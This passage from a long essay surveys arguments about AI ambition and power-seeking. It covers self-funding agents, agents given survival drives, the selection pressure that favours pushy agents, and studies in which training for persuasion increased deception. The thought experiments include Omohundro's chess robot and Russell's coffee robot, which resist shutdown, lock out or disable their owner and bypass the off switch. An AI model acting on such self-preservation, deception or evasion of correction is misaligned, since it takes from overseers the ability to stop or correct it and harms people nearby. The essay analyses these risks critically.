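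Models can also learn restraint by imitating people. In Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a blogger told two agents to earn money "by any means necessary", and the one with the smaller budget kept reminding itself to stay lawful and ethical. Human writing includes plenty of scrupulous people as well as schemers, so a model's behaviour depends partly on which of them the situation leads it to imitate.

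Still, the role-play reply matters less for an agent that stays in one role for months. An agent with lasting memory can read its own notes and resume the same plans. If it acts as an ambitious executive would, with access to the same bank account, the fact that it is only playing a part does little to protect its employer's competitors. Boudry himself says that the ability to adopt such roles is reason enough to deny today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. His objection doesn't remove this danger, though it is a reason to think that stable, far-reaching ambition is less likely than a single alarming conversation might suggest.

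### Drives that designers build in

Some researchers give machines drives on purpose. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It may learn very slowly if rewards are rare, as in a video game where the first points come only after the player has found a key and crossed several rooms. Intrinsic motivation is a reward for the activity itself, such as exploring, whether or not it scores points. One common form pays a bonus of

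β / √N

where N is how many times the agent has visited a place and β sets how much novelty counts. With β = 1, a room earns a bonus of 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed an influential early form of artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, and later researchers found that bonuses for novelty can make systems learn faster in games.

Curiosity of this sort is a drive, but a weak source of ambition, because the bonus shrinks as the agent explores and a video game has only so much to explore. Other drives come closer to ambition. Researchers have rewarded agents for "empowerment", roughly how much influence their actions have over what they will sense next, so that an agent prefers a room with four doors to a locked cupboard. They have also modelled achievement and power as motives in their own right. A programmer can therefore write something like a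 taste for power into a machine's reward, even though the machine has no hormones.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines with a stake in their own survival. They noted that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals these are. They argued that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have "its own meta-goal of self-preservation". Their model was homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature and chemistry within safe limits. They imagined robots made of soft materials full of sensors, which could detect a cut in their skin and repair it. They hoped that a robot concerned with its own survival would find creative solutions that nobody had programmed.

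A robot that only has to keep its temperature and battery charge within limits has a satiable goal, like a thermostat's. If the robot must also protect itself against future threats, its goal becomes more ambitious, because it can always add another spare battery or another safeguard. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, reports that Man and Damasio considered this danger and thought such a robot would not threaten people as long as it could also feel what others felt. They summed up the robot's rules as "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". The safety of the design then depends on the second rule, and a builder who could reliably give a machine empathy would already have solved much of the problem of choosing its goals.

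By 2026, programmers were giving language-model agents a financial version of the same stake. The Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project called Conway, checks its wallet regularly, saves money when the balance is low and stops running when the balance reaches zero. The rule appears in the project's description, signed by its creator Sigil: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Bankless reported in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026) that nobody had yet verified whether Conway's system worked at a meaningful scale. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the delay before people can respond to what AI does.

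Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) documented a similar experiment in Japan more fully. In *OpenLife*, they ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. They gave the agents no assigned task, only a budget, and treated running out of money as death. OpenClaw, the platform they built on, came with an instruction to have no independent goals and "not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, the researchers deleted this instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life. Afterwards, the agents did much more unprompted. They also devised a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new computer once the others agreed that its old computer had died.

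The agents failed as businesses, though. None earned enough to keep going once its starting balance of $600 ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid them an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came in mid-June, when a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, enough to cover eight hours. The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but they also kept control of the money and could stop any agent. The surge in unprompted activity is hard to interpret too, because the researchers changed other parts of the system during the run and the agents could find out what the experiment was about.

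None of this refutes Boudry, who thinks it foolish to give a machine a drive for self-preservation and would even drop Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence. But Qu and colleagues give reasons people might ignore him. A developer could take a share of what a self-funding agent earns, and an agent that could move between platforms would be harder for any one platform to shut down. Others might release such an agent just as an experiment.

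### The part of the objection that survives

Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. Masumori and colleagues' study of the OpenLife agents offers some support. It found that language models that competently solved problems given to them as tasks were markedly worse at finding and solving the problems whose solutions would have kept them running. If general ability brought a strong drive to survive, they should have done better.

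It doesn't follow that machines will lack ambition. Boudry writes that today's systems will sit there indefinitely if nobody asks them anything, but OpenClaw already wakes its agents on a timer. The conclusion would require developers and their customers to keep every powerful agent's goals limited, and training to produce the goals they chose. Neither condition is about evolution. The argument that nearly any lasting goal gives an agent some reason to survive doesn't depend on instinct either, so it needs a separate answer.

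Of the four routes, assignment has the most evidence, because people already tell agents to make money. Built-in drives exist too, though mostly in small experiments. There is much less evidence that training or imitation produces lasting, far-reaching goals. So for now, people can choose to leave out much of the ambition in AI systems. OpenClaw's default instructions left it out, and the researchers in Japan removed those instructions by editing a text file.

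## Competition as a source of ambition

A developer who leaves ambition out of an agent still has to compete with developers who put it in. If a shop's cautious agent wins fewer customers than a rival shop's pushier agent, the owner may replace it. Enough decisions like this would make cautious agents rare, even if no owner wanted that.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives the fullest version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He points out that natural selection can occur without genes wherever three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold, and he expects AI systems to meet all three.

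- Variation: agents differ from one another. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught.
- Retention: new agents resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing models, reuse training data and copy their rivals' best designs.
- Differential success (biologists say "differential fitness"): some kinds of agent spread faster than others, because more customers buy them or more developers imitate them.

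A small difference in success can be enough. Suppose an economy starts with equal numbers of obedient and pushy agents. The obedient ones increase by 10% a period and the pushy ones by 12%. After t periods, the pushy agents' share is

1.12ᵗ / (1.10ᵗ + 1.12ᵗ)

This comes to 71% after 50 periods, 86% after 100 and 97% after 200. No agent has changed its character, and the obedient agents have also grown to about 117 times their starting number after 50 periods. If a period is a month, 50 periods take about four years. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and AI generations can be short.

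He gives several reasons why pushy agents might have the advantage. An agent willing to break rules when it can get away with it has every option that a rule-abiding agent has, and some others. A firm is more likely to get rid of an agent that is easy to switch off than one that is closely integrated into its daily work. An agent that gains money and influence may serve its owner better, so other firms want one like it. An agent can also spread if it only appears useful.

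Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an agent's design spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the term even to an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems, because this reduces people's control. A program that is hard to uninstall could be selfish in this sense without valuing power or anything else. The argument gives a reason to expect ambition only in agents that plan. Among those, an agent that values a bigger budget will look for ways to get one, while an agent that doesn't will gain one only by luck.

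Evolution has also produced cooperation, as when vampire bats share blood with neighbours that failed to feed. Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms usually thought to produce such behaviour would protect people from AI. Animals return favours when they can expect favours back, but people may have little to offer machines far more capable than they are. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to us. The argument about favours is weaker for present agents, which depend on people for electricity, computers and money.

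### Selection by breeders

Boudry developed his comparison with dog breeding in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper with Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Puppies vary, they resemble their parents, and some leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders wanted them that way and didn't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it will apply to AI, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what gets to reproduce.

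A breeder could make a large difference in the growth example. Suppose firms recognise and withdraw 3% of the pushy agents each period. These agents then increase by only 8.6% a period (1.12 × 0.97 = 1.0864), and their share falls to 35% after 50 periods. Withdrawing 1.8% each period would be enough to cancel their advantage.

But firms can withdraw selfish agents only if they recognise them. Hendrycks compares the problem to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests. He also notes that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people often restrain themselves when they expect to be caught. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, agents would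 have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their developers noticing and responding.

This is a good reply to the idea of deliberate deception, but an agent can pass a test without hiding anything if the test doesn't measure the relevant behaviour. If a developer never checks how its agents treat an employer's competitors, the pushy ones will pass as easily as the rest.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could keep full control over which systems it copied and still select the most lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Such systems would have escaped human control over their reproduction, as domestic animals do when they go feral, and Boudry and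 Friederich consider this a grave danger. They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, but people might not like those plans either.

### Who does the choosing

AI development today looks much more like breeding than life in the wild. Companies decide which models to train and release, and customers decide which to use. An agent can't normally keep copies of itself running unless somebody provides an account and pays the bills. As Boudry and Friederich observe, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself with slight changes. The self-funding agents described in the last section are a small step towards the feral case. People could also lose influence more gradually, if AI systems did more and more of the design of their successors.

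For now, then, a lot depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, regulators set standards, and a serious failure can ruin a company. The security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am.

The comparison works less well when the buyer isn't the person at risk. A passenger who picks a careless airline may die in a crash, but a shop that picks a deceptive sales agent profits from deceiving its customers. The shop's owner might understand exactly how the agent behaves and choose it because it deceives. Regulation and liability could make the owner pay for the harm. Boudry and Friederich admit that this would be harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because AI has so many uses and its engineers understand its inner workings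 less well. They still see no reason why these difficulties would favour selfish systems.

### The pressure to give agents more discretion

Competition can also lead people to give AI systems more ambitious goals. In a scenario Hendrycks describes, a company's staff begin by checking everything its AI system produces. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they stop checking to save time. Staff who used to describe each advertisement in detail now tell the system to design a new campaign based on past successes. Later they give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

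Each step saves money, and a rival that takes it sooner starts saving sooner. A firm that wants another year of testing must accept a year at a disadvantage. A firm may end up with something like the company agent from the first section, though nobody planned this at the start.

States face a harsher version of the same choice. Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. If they refuse while the enemy goes ahead, they are certain to lose the war. Suppose they value defeat at 0, avoiding it at 100 and losing control at −500. Giving the weapons more autonomy has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so they do it. If the enemy reasons the same way and the two risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control (1 − 0.9² = 0.19), and neither side has gained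 an advantage. Both would be safer if they held back, but each would need to trust the other to do the same.

Hendrycks uses invented cases, but he also offers historical evidence. Developers have moved from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to systems that learn for themselves and are much harder to understand, a change he attributes to competition over performance. This history suggests that developers will give up some transparency for better results, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a known risk of losing control.

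### Training for sales, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether optimising language models for success with an audience makes them less honest. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, played by another language model, chose between them.

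The researchers trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message. They then compared the trained models with the originals on new material and had a third language model, GPT-4o, look for false or harmful content. The results for text feedback follow.

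| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of falsehood | Share of messages before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
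| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou report that the models made such changes despite instructions to stay truthful. They also measured populist language in the election task and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. The measures of harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both training methods.

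The study's best-known figures make the effect seem larger and more consistent than it was. Its abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training runs, and deception rose by 5.7% in the run with the 6.3% gain. That gain means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, not that it sold 6.3% more goods. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, does come from a single run, where the share of false posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate.

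El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again on average. Disinformation in elections did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This supports the claim that the training made the model more persuasive. However, the simulated audiences could not check the facts, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish a false claim.

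A related experiment, though not a direct replication, found a much stronger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and a reward for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. With a juror who was hard to persuade, the models invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. They also invented more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do. Some of the inventions may have been honest mistakes, since the models became worse at recognising their own false claims during training.

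Training for reward doesn't always have this effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of such training, half as many as Wei and colleagues used.

Models can also be dishonest when they compete, even without special training for it. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 leading models as they ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The models were instructed to run the business profitably, but neither encouraged to deceive nor told not to. Of the 2,583 emails they sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock.

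Natural selection will favour deception only if deception also helps agents succeed. Li and colleagues found that models that made more money when running a business alone were no more likely to send such emails, though this doesn't show whether the emails helped the models that sent them succeed. In a simulated bidding contest in *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents explicitly allowed to deceive did so more intensively but didn't win more often. A customer who catches a lie may leave, so the most successful agent could be one that lies rarely and convincingly.

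In Carlsmith's terms, the training in these experiments weakened the models' inhibition against lying. None of the experiments measured ambition, so they don't show whether the models valued power more than before. But weaker inhibitions make power-seeking more likely, even in an agent with modest ambition.

Developers can counteract the effect. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, some training on honest examples, and penalties for dishonest ones, but they still found the trade-off difficult. A developer who adds the penalties may therefore have a less persuasive product. As long as buyers pay for persuasion and aren't harmed by the lies, the developer's competitors have a reason to leave the penalties out.

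## Survival and resources as steps towards other goals

The POWER premise applies even to agents whose goals seem harmless. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the case with a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win as many games as it can against good players. Omohundro argued that the robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care, because the goal of winning would give it reasons to do many things besides play chess.

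### What a chess robot would do

The chess robot has a reason to improve itself, because a better way of searching through moves would help it in every later game. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent this by locking the robot out of its own code, since it would treat the lock as another problem to solve. Even if they gave it a revulsion at changing itself, it might build a separate program that played better chess. A careless change could also spoil every future game, so the robot has a reason to study how it works before changing anything.

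Omohundro also expected the robot to make its preferences consistent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay a fare for each move and end up where it started, with less money. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that is never open to such losses must behave as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would turn their goals into explicit utility functions.

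This is probably the weakest step. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument on the forum LessWrong, points out that people have inconsistent preferences but don't usually fall for the same money-losing trick repeatedly. A machine that was equally careful would have little reason to become perfectly consistent. It might even avoid reducing everything it cared about to a formula, in case the formula left something out. The rest of Omohundro's list doesn't depend on this step, though, because a robot with slightly inconsistent preferences still needs to stay switched on to win games.

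Another drive is to protect the goal itself. The robot has a reason to resist being reprogrammed to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess, which is a loss by the standards of its present goal. It also has a reason to protect its count of games won from tampering. The wording of the goal matters, because a robot whose goal was only a high number on its counter could stop playing and change the number.

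Omohundro allowed some exceptions. To deter attacks, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let others see it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he suggested that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a company's products.

The best-known drive is self-protection. Omohundro observed that when nervous onlookers ask roboticists about safety, a common answer is "We can always unplug it!" But a robot whose goal is to win games has a reason to prevent this, because it can't win while unplugged. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, and its goal gives it no reason not to. It would also benefit from keeping copies of its data in several places. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this argument, although some members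 of his audiences had shouted at him over it.

Finally, the robot has a reason to acquire resources and use them efficiently. More computing power lets it examine more moves, and money pays for chess books and tutors. It could buy computers or break into other people's, and nothing in its goal favors buying. It would also shift computing power between parts of its program as long as this won it more games.

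Each drive follows from the same reasoning: the robot takes an action if the action would lead to more wins and nothing in the robot's goal counts against it. The robot therefore has no objection of its own to robbing a bank, but robbery may not be its best plan, because police might confiscate the robot and it might earn enough by giving chess lessons. Omohundro proposed that cooperative goals and a legal system for machines, like the one people have, could counteract the drives.

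### A conclusion about means

Bostrom turned Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list has five:

- self-preservation;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals unchanged;
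- cognitive enhancement, or becoming more intelligent and better informed;
- technological perfection, or finding more efficient ways to turn what it has into what it wants;
- resource acquisition.

None of these requires the agent to feel anything. A traveller who wants to see her sister will look after her passport until she gets home because she needs it for the trip, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake.

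Bostrom attaches conditions to every item. A program that can copy itself doesn't need to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same final goals carries on. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. New technology is worth having only if its benefits outweigh the resources needed to develop it and learn to use it.

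The conditions under which agents would seek more resources matter most for the wider argument. Bostrom's most extreme case is a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with spacecraft that can build copies of themselves. After launching one such craft, it could colonise much of the universe using almost no more of its own resources, so even a small benefit would justify the expansion. But he also says that agents without such technology may often find it not worth investing in more resources, and that the same may be true of agents competing with others of similar strength. Present AI systems are much closer to these weaker agents.

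### The price of a cup of coffee

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the simpler example of a robot that fetches coffee. He explains that death isn't bad in itself for such a robot, but "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead".

Suppose the robot gets a utility of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There is a probability q that a person in the room will switch it off on the way. The robot can prevent this by disabling the person, which lowers its utility by c. If it leaves the person alone, its expected utility is 1 − q. If it disables the person, it is sure to deliver the coffee, and its utility is 1 − c. It therefore disables the person whenever q is greater than c.

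If q = 0.01 and c = 0, disabling the person is worth 1 and leaving them alone is worth 0.99, so the robot attacks to avoid a 1% risk of failing to get the coffee. If c rises to 0.05 and q stays the same, attacking is worth 0.95, so the robot leaves them alone. But if the person then becomes nervous and q rises to 0.1, leaving them alone is worth 0.9 and the robot attacks. A fixed penalty for hurting people may therefore fail just when someone is most likely to reach for the switch.

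The cost c can come from the robot's goal, if its designers included a penalty for hurting people, or from its surroundings, if the person might fight back. The probability q also depends on the surroundings. In an empty room, q is 0 and the robot has nothing to gain from defending itself. If it can't reach the person, it can't attack, however large q is. The robot's goal of getting coffee is just as strong in all these cases, so the goal alone doesn't determine whether it will resist. Predicting that also requires knowing which actions the robot can take and their likely results.

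### The 2019 exchange

In 2019, Russell, LeCun, Zador and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued about this robot under a Facebook post in which LeCun shared the article he and Zador had written for *Scientific American*. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion. Russell said it was trivial to construct a model in which the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has a button that disables the person. If there is any chance that the person will switch the robot off, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button.

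Russell was right about his model, in which c = 0. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards, and he compared the idea to building cars without brakes. A safeguard raises c in the calculation. Zador pointed out that people might also retaliate, or build robots to protect themselves, which would raise c too. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the obvious answer.

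Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Safeguards against this are hard to write. Suppose designers give the robot a penalty of 0.05 for hurting anyone, but locking the kitchen door reduces its reward by only 0.001. With q = 0.01, locking the door is worth 0.999 and leaving it open is worth 0.99, so the robot locks its owner out. If the designers then add a penalty for locking doors, the robot might send the owner on a false errand instead. To make the robot safe with penalties, they would have to foresee every harmful route that reduces its reward by less than q. Russell elsewhere compares writing such restrictions to writing tax law without loopholes for superintelligent taxpayers.

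LeCun wanted a way to add new terms to an objective when problems appeared, because he didn't expect designers to foresee everything. He thought this would be much easier with machines than with people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the same example supported his own position, because a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

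Facebook's experience supports both of them, but its software had no plan to prevent the correction. A more capable agent might have one. A coffee robot that expects an update to make it fetch tea has a reason to block the update, the same reason the chess robot has for avoiding draughts. LeCun's method therefore works best when agents are too weak to interfere with it or when their goals already include accepting corrections.

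LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, and cited orangutans, which are not social and don't try to dominate one another. In the coffee calculation, however, an instrumental reason is as strong as the loss it prevents. If the coffee were worth 1,000 instead of 1, with q still at 0.01, the robot would accept any cost below 10 to avoid being switched off. (LeCun's other replies, that machines are physically vulnerable and that specialised AI police could defeat a rogue system, concern the MEANS and CONTROL premises.)

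Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success, but Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He also worried that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system even if everybody else knew how to build a safe one.

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the debate, improves LeCun's case. A robot that can carry out requests it was never specifically trained for has to infer from "fetch the coffee" that the speaker wants a drink soon, that a picture of coffee won't do and that it shouldn't take an absurdly long route. It would be odd if the same understanding led it to conclude that killing someone on the way was fine. General intelligence might therefore provide some safeguards.

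This is a good reply to the idea of a brilliant machine that takes every order literally, but a robot can understand what its owner means without having the goal of doing it. A commenter on the post imagined a robot whose real goal was to satisfy as many requests as possible. It would fetch the coffee properly while engineering creatures in the basement that constantly made easier requests. So whether the safeguards come automatically depends on whether training makes the agent care about what people mean, as well as understand it.

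### Short tasks and easy goals

LeCun first replied to Russell that the robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee. This is true if its goal is to deliver only one cup, but the owner may want to stop it before then, for example if it is about to run over the cat.

A longer task requires a larger penalty. Suppose the robot has to fetch one coffee a day for ten years, or about 3,650 coffees, each worth 1. On the first morning there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good. If it leaves that person alone, it loses an expected 36.5 coffees. A penalty of 0.05 was enough to protect someone from the robot with a single errand, but no penalty below 36.5 would deter this one.

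An agent whose goal is easy to meet poses a different problem, because it might keep checking endlessly that it has succeeded, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Jason Crawford (2023), a critic of the argument, accepts that extreme pressure to optimise could make a modest goal dangerous. But he sees no reason for anyone to apply such pressure, since a factory owner wants to sell paperclips at a profit and endless checking would be a terrible investment.

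Crawford's objection is persuasive when the agent counts the costs its owner cares about. Once the agent is almost certain it has its paperclips, the price of electricity might stop it from checking again. But a sensible owner may care about the electricity bill and not about harm to strangers. An agent that counts only the costs this owner cares about won't build a fortress around its paperclips, but it might still dump waste in a river if that is cheaper than treating it.

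### When an agent should welcome the off switch

Some goals give an agent a reason to let people switch it off. An agent that wants to reduce a building's electricity use might benefit from being shut down. The coffee robot might too, if its owner plans to replace it with a better model. If the old robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time and the new one 99.9%, accepting replacement raises the chance of delivery by 0.9 percentage points. As Bostrom's remark about copies suggests, survival is useful to an agent only if its goal would be less well served without the agent.

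Russell's more general proposal is to give a robot the goal of satisfying human preferences but leave it uncertain what they are. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and give a person the chance to switch it off. If the robot is uncertain what people want, it can treat the person's decision as evidence.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6, so the robot should leave the switch alone. Waiting is still best if the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, because it is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5.

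The robot stops being cautious if it becomes too confident. At 95% confidence, acting at once is worth 0.9 and waiting for the same fallible person is worth 0.85, so it should bypass the switch. With these numbers, it should do so whenever its confidence exceeds 90%, the rate at which the person decides correctly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where people communicate their preferences to the robot. If the people are not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

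### How far "most goals" reaches

*AI prediction case study 5* separates a weak and a strong version of Omohundro's thesis about AI drives. The weak version, that an ordinary AI design could develop these drives, is nearly certain according to the paper. The strong version, that such a design very probably would develop them, needs further assumptions. The paper tests the thesis against people, who are intelligent and have goals, yet many never try to become more rational and some turn down powerful careers.

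A commenter rightly objected that instrumental convergence isn't refuted when people give up a useful thing for something they value more. Money can still be useful to someone who spends her savings on a holiday in Tahiti, for example. But her choice does show that an agent can stop collecting something it finds useful, which is what matters if the worry is about agents that never stop.

Even without a formal proof, the examples support the limited claim that an agent with a goal it expects to advance in the future usually has some reason to stay in operation, keep that goal and gain resources, other things being equal. The reason may be very weak, and lawful work may serve the goal better than theft. The claim also leaves "most goals" undefined. More resources would serve many possible goals, but developers don't pick goals at random, and mathematicians who try to prove the claim have to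 decide how much weight to give each goal. An instrumental reason to stay in operation could lead a coffee robot to charge its battery overnight, which is harmless, or to lock its owner out of the kitchen, which is dangerous.

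## Power: what the proofs show and what they leave open

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried several times to prove that power is useful for most goals. Their results depend heavily on how they define power and how they count goals.

### Three kinds of power

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three things that people mean by "power" when they argue about AI.

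- Resource control is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to people, such as money, oxygen or lithium, and to direct what other people do.
- Goal-robust power is the ability to reach a particular goal even when plans go wrong. If two people take the same bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of it, because she can still catch her flight if the bus breaks down.
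- Goal-agnostic power is usefulness for many different goals. An agent has it if an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants would still expect it to get what it wants.

A position can give someone a lot of one kind of power and little of another. The President of the United States controls enormous resources, but the job would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid journalists. A mathematician might cross the street for $10 million but refuse to work for years to earn it, because she would rather work on theorems.

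People have most to fear from an agent with resource control, but the usual argument for the POWER premise better supports a claim about goal-robust power. An agent with a distant goal has good reason to prepare for setbacks, but it may not need to seize anything. Levinstein and Rushing imagine someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter. He could become famous for something else, pay people to follow him, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow him. The best plan depends on his talents and how much money he has.

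In another of Levinstein and Rushing's examples, an agent wants to calculate digits of pi. It could capture the world's chip factories, but it might do better to keep a healthy economy going, which can repair factories and design better chips. An agent that saw people as a real threat to its survival, or needed huge amounts of a material they also needed, would have more reason to take over. Levinstein and Rushing therefore recommend agnosticism until we know more about an agent's goals and abilities. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

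### A fork in the corridor

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate something close to goal-agnostic power. It uses a Markov decision process, a model like a one-player board game in which each square is one of a fixed list of states the world can be in. In each state the agent chooses an action, which sets the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state.

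A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns at least as much reward over time as any other. The discount rate, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts. As γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as the next one.

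Suppose a cleaning robot stands at a fork in a corridor. If it goes left, it enters a cupboard and switches off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a hall with three rooms and can settle permanently in any one of them. The cupboard and the three rooms each have a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently at random. The robot maximizes its average reward over the long run, so the moment it spends in the hall makes no difference.

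Each place has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The robot goes left only if the cupboard is best, so the probability that it goes right is 3/4. With 1,000 rooms on the right, the probability would be 99.9%. The robot is likely to go right even without any fear of the cupboard, because most of the places are on the right.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state, s, by averaging over the reward functions an agent might have:

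POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent with an optimal policy would collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step, so power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, the power of the cupboard is 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The power of the hall is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

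The theorem also covers values that aren't chosen at random. Suppose the robot values the cupboard at 3 and the rooms at 2, 1 and 0, so it goes left. There are 24 ways to shuffle these values among the four places, and the cupboard gets the highest value in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues count how many of the shuffled versions favour each direction, and here 18 favour going right and 6 favour going left.

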